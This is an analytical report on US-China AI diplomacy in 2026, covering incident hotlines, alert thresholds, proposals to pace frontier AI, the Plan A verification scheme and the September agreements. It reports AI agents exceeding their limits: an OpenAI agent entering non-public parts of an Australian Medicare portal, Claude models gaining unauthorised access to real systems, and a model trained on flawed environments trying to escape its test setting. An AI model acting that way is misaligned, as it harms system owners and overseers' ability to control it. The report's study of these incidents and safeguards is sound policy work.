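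They want civilians at both ends because political quarrels disrupt military contacts more easily. In September, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University instead proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang was thinking of a different emergency, in which one country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack. In that case, the officers who might retaliate need to hear the explanation. If a company's AI agent gets out of control, civilians who can telephone the company are more useful. The governments could use both lines if they decided beforehand which incidents each would handle.

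Choosing the right ministry doesn't guarantee a reply. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials avoid communicating with Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. Elmgren and Koh hope that alerts could reach specialists at the Cyberspace Administration without first going up the political chain, because the agency is close to the leadership and has technical staff. But those specialists may still not be allowed to reply.

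One remedy would be to authorise duty officers in advance to confirm that a message has arrived, pass it to technical staff, and say when to expect an answer. The political reply could follow later. The American side needs the same arrangement because, as Asia Society points out, no single American institution is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on reducing AI risks.

### The balloon and the Defense Telephone Link

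The two governments already have a hotline between Beijing and Washington, set up in 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, set up in 2008. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the Defense Telephone Link the same day, but the Chinese military did not take the call. China's defence ministry later said that the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

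According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. They add that the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. If that rule applied in 2023, Austin was asking for a call sooner than the procedure allowed. An AI channel with the same rule would be too slow for most of the events it is meant to cover.

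Hotlines have sometimes worked. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to reassure his counterpart that none was coming. Ruhl also warns that governments keep most crisis communications secret, so the public record may overrepresent failures.

The balloon incident is an imperfect comparison for a channel that carries warnings. Austin was calling about an aircraft the Americans had just shot down, so Wei could expect an uncomfortable conversation and little benefit from it. With an AI alert, the country whose system has gone wrong makes the call, and the other country has good reason to listen. The equivalent in the balloon incident would have been a call from Beijing when the balloon first drifted off course. It entered American airspace on 28 January, and China publicly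 described it as a stray weather balloon on 3 February, the day after the Americans revealed it.

An AI channel would have to overcome something closer to that earlier silence. A government that has had an embarrassing accident may never call, though officials tend to worry about whether the other side will answer. A warning can also reveal a weakness. Elmgren and Koh give the example of criminals stealing a frontier model. If Washington told Beijing, Chinese intelligence would learn that a copy of an American model was in circulation and might try to get it before the police did.

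### What the message contains

Elmgren and Koh would restrict messages to factual, technical information about the incident. They suggest basing a shared template on existing systems for recording AI incidents, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. Those systems are a good source of common terms, but people write the reports after an event, when they know much more, so an official in the first hour would need a far shorter form.

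Jiang's hotline would let a government say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The third option is the most valuable because it will often be the only one a government can honestly choose. Without it, a cautious official would wait until the investigation was finished before using the hotline.

A government that had ordered an attack could use the same words, so a bare assurance would not be worth much. The sender can make it more believable by including facts that the receiver can check. An illustrative first alert, which neither government has proposed, might contain:

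- when the sender noticed the event and when it probably began
- which of the receiver's networks the system reached, and from which addresses
- whether the system is still running, and what the sender has done to stop it
- whether the sender considers the event accidental, unauthorised or unexplained
- a technical contact and the time of the next update

Chinese engineers could check the addresses and times in the alert against their own records within hours. The alert would not name the model, describe its abilities or explain how it got in, so it would disclose little that the receiver couldn't find in its own logs. If the sender knew of a flaw in software that both countries use, it could withhold the details until a fix was ready. The receiver might resent that, because its computers would stay exposed in the meantime.

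If two automated defence systems start attacking each other, as Jiang fears, the damage may be done in seconds, before anyone can use a hotline. To address that danger, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes, in a piece published alongside Jiang's, that only humans could start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A hotline could still help to prevent people from escalating the conflict after the first exchange.

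### After the alert

An alert does little good if neither side knows what to do with it. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries share neither criteria for when an incident deserves notice nor an understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He worries that one country could still misread a technical event as an attack.

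The sender of an alert should get the company to stop the system, preserve the logs and send updates. The receiver's duties are less clear. It should confirm receipt and check its own networks, but it can't promise to do nothing, because the alert might be false. It could promise to use the line to ask about the event before treating it as deliberate, unless the attack is still doing damage. All of this would be voluntary in Elmgren and Koh's design, which would make agreement easier but compliance less likely.

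The joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose would give both sides a reason to be honest in the first message. If American officials called a break-in an accident, they would know that Chinese specialists with their own logs would question them about it weeks later. A lie might go undetected in one review, but lying repeatedly would be risky. The reviewers could also ask when each government first knew, whether the event had met the threshold, and how long the message took to reach someone who understood it.

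The governments should set a deadline for a preliminary review, perhaps 30 days. They took five months to meet about the Hainan collision, and after that long an AI company may have replaced the model involved. They would also need the company to attend, or at least to provide a written account. American companies facing lawsuits at home will resist giving one to Beijing, so the US government would probably have to summarise it.

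### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that the government says were not public. The case did not involve a hotline, and Australia is an American ally, but the dates are well documented, so it is a useful test of how thresholds and deadlines would work. Most of the dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on accounts by OpenAI, the Guardian and TechCrunch.

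| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovered this while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face incident | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence | 89 |
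| 22 September | The agency first contacted OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly called the incident a "hack" | 98 |

OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach. A meeting between senior people is evidently no substitute for a procedure that requires someone to report an incident.

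A deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the breach would have shortened only the last part of the delay. The next table assumes that OpenAI discovered it on 15 August.

| Deadline for telling the victim | Latest date of notice | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after discovery | 16 August | 25 |
| 72 hours after discovery | 18 August | 23 |
| 15 days after discovery | 30 August | 11 |
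| When the investigation is complete | No fixed date | None |

Even the strictest of these rules would have left Australia uninformed for 59 days, because OpenAI didn't know about the incident for the first 58. Better monitoring inside the company could have saved more time than any deadline. The difference between 24 and 72 hours is small by comparison, so negotiators could accept the longer limit for incidents already over and keep the shorter one for systems still running.

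Twelve more days passed between OpenAI's email and the agency's first request for details. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and a named contact backed by a duty officer would have removed most of that delay. Bessent could fix this part of the problem most easily, since it requires only a list of names and a staff rota.

The threshold matters more than the deadline, because an event below it produces no alert. OpenAI says its agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese also says the agent wrote files to an internal server. Australian investigators were still examining that allegation in late September, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Neither side has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records. The table applies four thresholds to these facts. The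 first two come from the proposals, and the others are illustrations.

| Threshold | Would the breach have met it? |
|---|---|
| It could affect national security (Bessent) | Probably not |
| It endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No |
| An AI system changed something on another government's computers | Disputed |
| An AI system entered a non-public part of another government's computers without permission | Yes |

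Under either proposed threshold, Washington would not have had to alert Beijing if OpenAI's agent had done the same thing to a Chinese health ministry. The channel is supposed to prevent misunderstandings, and even an intrusion that did little damage could cause one. Chinese investigators who found an American intruder on a government server would probably suspect espionage, because they wouldn't know that it had only been looking for statistics.

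A sensible test for reporting an event would therefore be how it would look to the other government if that government discovered it independently. Any unauthorised entry into a government system would qualify. For most such cases, a confidential notice within 72 hours would be enough, and the emergency line could keep a threshold like Elmgren and Koh's. The Medicare case is much better evidence for routine notices than for the emergency line, since nothing about it required a decision within minutes.

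### A hotline or regular talks

By November, Bessent was saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how the governments would handle alerts. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but if they hadn't, they had agreed on little more than wanting a channel.

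Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, explains why even a modest channel could be worth having. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation. The channel would fail as arms control because it wouldn't restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. But it could succeed as a confidence-building measure if officials on both sides use it and believe some of what they hear, which is an easier standard to meet.

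Officials are more likely to do so if they already know each other, which is a reason to hold regular talks, as Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology recommend. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges, to keep the channel in working order. The Americans and the Soviets did something similar with their hotline, whose operators sent each other test messages every hour, including passages of literature. The messages revealed no secrets, but they confirmed to both sides that the line worked and that somebody was at the other end.

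Ruhl goes further, arguing that China's record of ignoring calls may be an even stronger reason to invest in hotlines, because the two countries need to build a shared culture of using them. This is a little too convenient, since answered calls would presumably have counted in favour of hotlines too. The record does support building the habit with messages that are easy to answer, such as those about closed cases like the Medicare breach. Each government could send the other a short account of a closed case every month, followed by a practice alert twice a year. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests beginning with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

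When a government cancels regular talks, a hotline attached to them may stop working too. Beijing never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link in 2022, but Elmgren and Koh write that it made the link effectively unusable by cancelling the military talks around it. They would place the AI channel within the new dialogue or alongside it. Placing it alongside is safer, because duty officers with their own budget and schedule can keep exchanging test messages while the ministers aren't speaking.

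## Deciding whether to discuss slowing AI development

An incident channel is useful only after an AI system has caused trouble. The Center for American Progress (CAP) also wanted the September delegates to ask whether companies are building AI systems faster than anyone can learn to control them. It wanted the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", which means deliberately moderating the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. This goes further towards limits on AI than the other September proposals, although CAP doesn't name a particular limit.

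### CAP's plan for the meeting

CAP proposes that the American delegation open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face breach and take questions from the Chinese delegates. The Americans would then ask directly whether China is open to developing ways to pace AI. To support the idea of a briefing, CAP quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner thinks that honestly showing what Americans are observing is "a huge way to influence China".

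The order makes sense because if the Americans began by asking about slowing down, Chinese officials would probably hear another attempt to hold their industry back. After an account of an American company's failure, the same question sounds more like a response to a real problem. But OpenAI had already published a technical report on the breach, and Chinese specialists had probably read it, so the Americans would need to bring people who could answer questions the report left open. Most of those people work at OpenAI.

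If the Chinese showed interest, CAP would aim for five results. Besides a hotline and a joint definition of a security threat, it recommends:

- a working group on pacing, with officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations from both countries, and a date for its next meeting before the end of the year
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and control (containing and monitoring systems that might not)
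- a joint statement in which Trump and Xi affirm their concern about loss of control and commit their governments to discussing pacing

The working group would compare how each country already uses tests and restrictions to slow risky releases. This would be awkward for the United States, whose framework for frontier models was secret. CAP also wants Washington to consult its allies before seriously considering joint testing with China, so the group could not move quickly.

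The presidential statement would go a step further than the one Kimmel wants because it would mention pacing, but it would not oblige either country to slow down. CAP wants it because CAP thinks companies and researchers may not work seriously on pacing until a government treats it as at least a possibility. This is a sensible use of a statement, since somebody has to design the methods before governments can decide whether to use them.

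### The employees' letter

CAP relies heavily on warnings from the people who build AI models. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

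By the next day, 1,224 people had signed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reproduces the full text. The blogger Willison later recorded 1,324. Signatories made up about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to an early count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. So the letter doesn't show what most employees think. The names matter more than the number, because they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

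Both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that at some point AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. On 4 June, it had already become the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

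The wording helped attract signatures but was ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean anything from preventing more break-ins to preventing human extinction. Zvi agreed but thought the ambiguity was right, since people who disagree about the danger can still prepare for it together. The same ambiguity would probably help the US and Chinese governments sign a statement, but it would cause problems as soon as they had to decide when to slow down.

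### What the companies said next

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, distinguishes two kinds of pacing. Pacing within a company means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict. Pacing across the industry requires coordination with government that outsiders can verify. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

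On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

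A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Antitrust law also makes it harder for American companies to agree on a slowdown among themselves. Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure, but also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. This legal obstacle is a good reason for governments to be involved, whatever the companies' motives.

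Anthropic's record gives some idea of what extra time can achieve. In April it stopped changing the environments in which its models practise tasks for about a month, because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and fixed them before putting them back into use. The freeze was evidently useful but not enough. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it suspects that faults it had missed contributed. After the summer's incidents, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built better monitoring.

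### Publishing safety research without a promise in return

CAP wants American companies to publish their alignment and control research even if Chinese companies don't. It argues that such techniques give nobody a lasting competitive advantage, and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else will build an uncontrollable model. Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models, and everyone who used those models would benefit.

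The events of July support this. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted the investigation in which it found three incidents of its own. Anthropic also used details OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its models. None of this required a promise from Anthropic to OpenAI, and a Chinese developer could have read the same disclosure.

Pachocki gives a reason to doubt CAP's claim, writing that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human wishes, and it became essential to the first successful chatbots. A company that kept such a method to itself would have had a considerable advantage for a while. The claim is therefore too broad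 when applied to training methods.

It holds up much better for incident reports and testing practices. Anthropic has published advice for outside organisations that test its models. It recommends cutting off internet access by default, letting the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and stating the limits as instructions. This advice could prevent another breach without helping anyone build a stronger model.

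Other results fall in between. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. A Chinese company that read about this might check its own training environments for such flaws, which would make its models safer and possibly more capable. By Sheehan's rule of thumb, the result is worth sharing if it would improve safety much more than capability.

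Publishing research also helps only if someone uses the results. Concordia AI found that China's own growing research had not led to better safeguards against loss of control in Chinese models, and American papers might not change that. Still, the United States could publish incident reports and testing methods immediately, without asking Beijing for anything. The governments would need to negotiate only over research that might help a rival catch up, and they would need their companies' consent because companies do most of that research.

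### Plan A

Plan A describes what an agreement to slow AI development might look like. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published it in July as a detailed story of the years up to 2040. Plan A's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not agreed to delay it.

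Kimmel describes Plan A as envisaging declarations of computing power and a training pause by 2029. Those are only its first steps. The main sequence, as told in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), runs as follows:

1. The United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and temporarily stop training new models. People can keep using the existing ones.
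2. After long negotiations, companies resume training under "total research transparency". They publish their algorithms and training methods but keep the parameters of frontier models closed.
3. In the early 2030s, the two governments set a shared ceiling on what models may be able to do, and raise it together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause again, at about the level of the best human experts, and put those AI systems to work on alignment.
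5. Around 2040, if they are confident that alignment is solved, they allow development to continue. If they aren't, the pause goes on.

The planners prefer this to a permanent halt because they doubt that any treaty would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about three decades, and the last one expired in 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

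Kokotajlo doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse. 80,000 Hours' late-July podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives the authors' estimate that something like Plan A has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

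### How inspectors would check

Neither country would have to trust the other, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors would follow new chips from those factories to licensed data centres, and use sales records to trace chips already sold. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author, Scott Alexander, helped write the plan. It calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

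Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap a data centre's network and record evidence of the computations. The operator commits to the records in advance, and inspectors check a random sample in a sealed-off environment, for example by running the same computation again. These checks could show whether the machines were running an approved model for customers or training a new one.

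80,000 Hours puts the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap by the industry's standards, but the equipment is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes tests at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Amodo sells engineering work in this field, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the technology as promising. Astral Codex Ten expects the technology to take one to two years to prepare.

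A pause creates a further danger if companies keep adding chips while it lasts. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would restart the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power, and AI could improve even faster than before. Plan A deals with this by making the new data centres easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them, so each government would destroy its machines rather than lose them.

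This is the least convincing part of the plan. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had started a dangerous AI project. It also notes that the two governments would have no agreed procedure for settling such disputes before using the destruction switch. A Plan A co-author replied that muddling through with more information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a president would have to accept the vulnerability before knowing whether muddling through would work.

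Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president can't simply order any of this, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the companies' objections.

### "We can't pause"

At a public event on 8 September, Bessent rejected the idea of a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." CAP quotes him in its report but still proposes the talks on pacing.

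Part of his statement is a prediction about China that nobody had yet tested by asking. CAP notes that his reasoning would allow him to change his mind if China cooperates, though it concedes that Washington might not move even then. Asking would carry almost no risk, but China could also say yes at almost no risk, and critics of the talks already suspect Beijing of using negotiations to gain time. Letting foreign specialists test a monitoring device in a Chinese data centre would be stronger evidence that China would cooperate.

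In the rest of his statement, he assumes that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down alone. Kokotajlo disputes this. He now thinks Washington should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress largely depends on American progress and would slow down too. This would also partly meet Yuyuan Tantian's demand that American rules bind American companies.

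*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by absorbing knowledge from the leader. Each month, the absorbed knowledge adds progress equal to about 10.6 percent of the current gap. This is 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but the contribution shrinks as the gap closes. The follower would draw level in less than eight months if it kept its starting speed, but it needs 12 because it has less and less to copy.

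Those 12 months are an assumption, though. Gan took that figure and the six-month gap from the AI Futures Project, then calculated the 81 percent that would produce the 12 months. The model therefore shows what follows from the planners' beliefs but can't confirm them. The six-month gap seems about right, since Epoch AI, a research group cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

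This argument is a problem for some opponents of a pause. American security agencies say that distillation is the core of leading Chinese companies' AI development. If they are right, those companies would struggle to overtake an American industry that had paused, because they would soon have no better models to copy. If the companies could make good progress without American models, a unilateral pause would be much riskier, but distillation would also be a smaller grievance.

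Even on Gan's assumptions, a one-sided pause is safe only for a while. A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate, because a country that cheats can catch up faster. In his example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 after two years. In month 18.9 this time falls below 6.89 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to month 31.8, and a verified commitment by both countries to safety research would postpone it to month 25.5.

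Plan A's second pause is supposed to last about 60 months. Gan's figures use invented values for what each country gains, so they don't forecast when Plan A would fail. They do show that its planners need much cheaper monitoring or an effective limit on new chips, and that a short pause is easier to defend than a long one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes the related concession that a badly run pause can use up a country's lead and the public's patience without making AI safer.

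### Bargaining from behind

Kimmel doubts that China would agree to limits while its AI is weaker. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, on which China appears to be racing to reach parity with the United States before it will negotiate. In July 2020, when Washington wanted China to join its arms control talks with Russia, a senior Chinese diplomat, Fu Cong, said that China would be happy to take part if the Americans first cut their arsenal to the size of China's. An AI limit agreed today could likewise keep China in second place. Kimmel adds that Beijing may see proposals like Plan A as a covert way to contain it.

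Plan A's supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. Astral Codex Ten says an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing. Plan A is also designed to let other countries catch up by reading the leaders' published research. This design answers Kimmel's objection but confirms the American fear that limits help rivals. A version that preserved the American lead would win support more easily in Washington, but Beijing would have good reason to refuse it.

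The nuclear comparison fits AI only if China expects to catch up. A country can reach nuclear parity by building warheads for long enough, and its rival's existing warheads don't help the rival build new ones faster. AI systems that do AI research might help the leading country build better systems faster, so a small lead could keep growing. In that case China would gain more from an early agreement than from waiting. But Chinese leaders would have to believe this, and the critical review of Plan A argues that they probably won't. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and its leaders may see a gap of a few months in AI as temporary. A Plan A author conceded in reply that this view would seriously weaken the argument.

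CAP suggests a different motive for Beijing, the Communist Party's own survival, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's rule. CAP thinks the Party is probably confident it can handle Chinese companies and worries more about an American laboratory that rushes out a model under pressure from investors and competitors. CAP finds some support for this view in Xi's July remarks about human control.

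This is a plausible reason for Chinese officials to attend the briefing and ask hard questions. It is an incomplete argument for mutual pacing, because a government that fears American models and trusts its own will want the Americans to slow down but see little need to do so itself. CAP would also have to persuade Beijing that a Chinese model could escape its developer's control. The Party might accept that more readily from Chinese researchers than from American diplomats.

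The parity objection is weaker against CAP's proposal than against Plan A. Discussing how to pace AI doesn't lock either country into its current position, and China could refuse any limit the working group later proposed. R Street, which rejects enforceable limits, could accept the discussion for the same reason.

### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these arguments turn on facts. The table suggests what would help to establish them.

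| Disputed fact | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether China would consider pacing | Beijing's answer to a direct question, followed by something costly, such as delaying a model after a failed safety test or admitting inspectors to a data centre |
| How much Chinese progress depends on American models | Whether Chinese progress slows when American companies hold back their best models or block distillation more effectively |
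| Whether a small lead in AI grows by itself | Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether the gap between the countries widens as it does |
| Whether inspectors could catch a cheat | Trials in full-sized data centres in which experts try to hide a training run, and an independent attempt to locate every chip a company has sold |
| Whether extra time makes AI safer | Whether companies that pause to fix their training then have fewer and milder incidents than before |

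The first question was the easiest to investigate, and the September talks were a good occasion for it. Verification trials could begin in American data centres or in a third country without any agreement on pacing. Whether a lead grows by itself is the most worrying question, because clear evidence might arrive only after one country was too far ahead to want a deal.

Better evidence would not resolve the disagreement about how much risk to accept. Suppose a one-year joint pause would halve the chance of losing control of AI but give China a 50% chance of catching up with the US. Bessent and Kokotajlo could agree on both estimates and still disagree about whether to accept the pause.

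## What the two governments agreed, compared with the proposals

When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xi and Trump agreed on nothing that would slow AI development, and their governments made no binding agreement on AI during the visit or later that autumn.

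### Two official versions

The White House published its account late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government's English text came out the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. Both governments describe the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes in full.

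| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
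| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the American version doesn't limit the dialogue to machines far more capable than people. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House says both sides agreed to use the term. The Chinese list doesn't include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

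This mismatch could cause trouble on an incident line. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would call it an AI incident. An American lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting it could question whether the agent was intelligent enough to count as SI. Trump and Xi don't seem to have resolved the mismatch when they met again in November. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Paul Triolo had expected the first talks to settle little more than basic terms, but the governments didn't fully settle even those.

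Both texts call the November meeting the "next" exchange, so both governments thought a first one had already happened. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade consultations, under the trade consultation mechanism. The September talks that analysts had spent weeks advising on therefore took place within a trade negotiation. Kimmel had wanted to leave export controls to the economic talks so that other officials could discuss safety, but the two governments discussed AI safety in the economic talks instead.

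Tariffs and AI are again separate items on the Chinese list, fifth and seventh. The Foreign Ministry answered questions about the dialogue four days after the Commerce Ministry's announcement. It isn't clear which of the two ministries, if either, will run the dialogue.

### What the texts leave out

The White House text doesn't define what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text doesn't either. Neither passage on AI names an official, mentions a working group or sets any date after November. Neither singles out a risk, such as pathogens or loss of control, or mentions distillation. The conditions that Yuyuan Tantian set in August, including proof that American rules bind American companies, are missing too.

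Lack of time explains some of this. In early October, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the schedule had been very tight and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The claim about the schedule is plausible, since Bessent and He Lifeng met only four days before the presidents did.

But the governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for that, but was also willing to keep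 talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two positions are compatible as long as the two governments only talk. If they agreed on a rule, Beijing would probably want to take it to the United Nations, and Washington would probably object.

The presidents differed in a similar way. In the Chinese account of their meeting on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, work together to prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control. In the same account, as reported in Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), Trump replied that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. But the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as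 urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. A government's account of a private meeting tends to make the other leader sound more agreeable, so Trump's public resistance is probably the better guide to what he would sign.

### Plans for the November exchange

Yuyuan Tantian suggested three subjects for November. First, the two countries would work out how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. Second, they would settle the details of incident notification: which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. Third, they would place AI governance in a wider setting that gives China a full part and lets more countries be heard.

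The second subject is the most useful because it addresses questions that the September texts left out. It also goes further than the American designs. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary channel, but under the Chinese account, a government that fails to report would face some consequence. The US government would find that hard to accept, because OpenAI's breaches show that it can't be sure of learning about an incident in time. Kratsios's objection applies directly to the third subject.

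Bessent described an American agenda that overlaps only in part. EconoTimes reports that he wanted to discuss incident alerts, checks on advanced systems before their release, and human authority over consequential decisions. Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news site Caixin, argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Pre-release testing would suit a second meeting because both governments already do some of it at home and could compare procedures without exchanging dangerous details.

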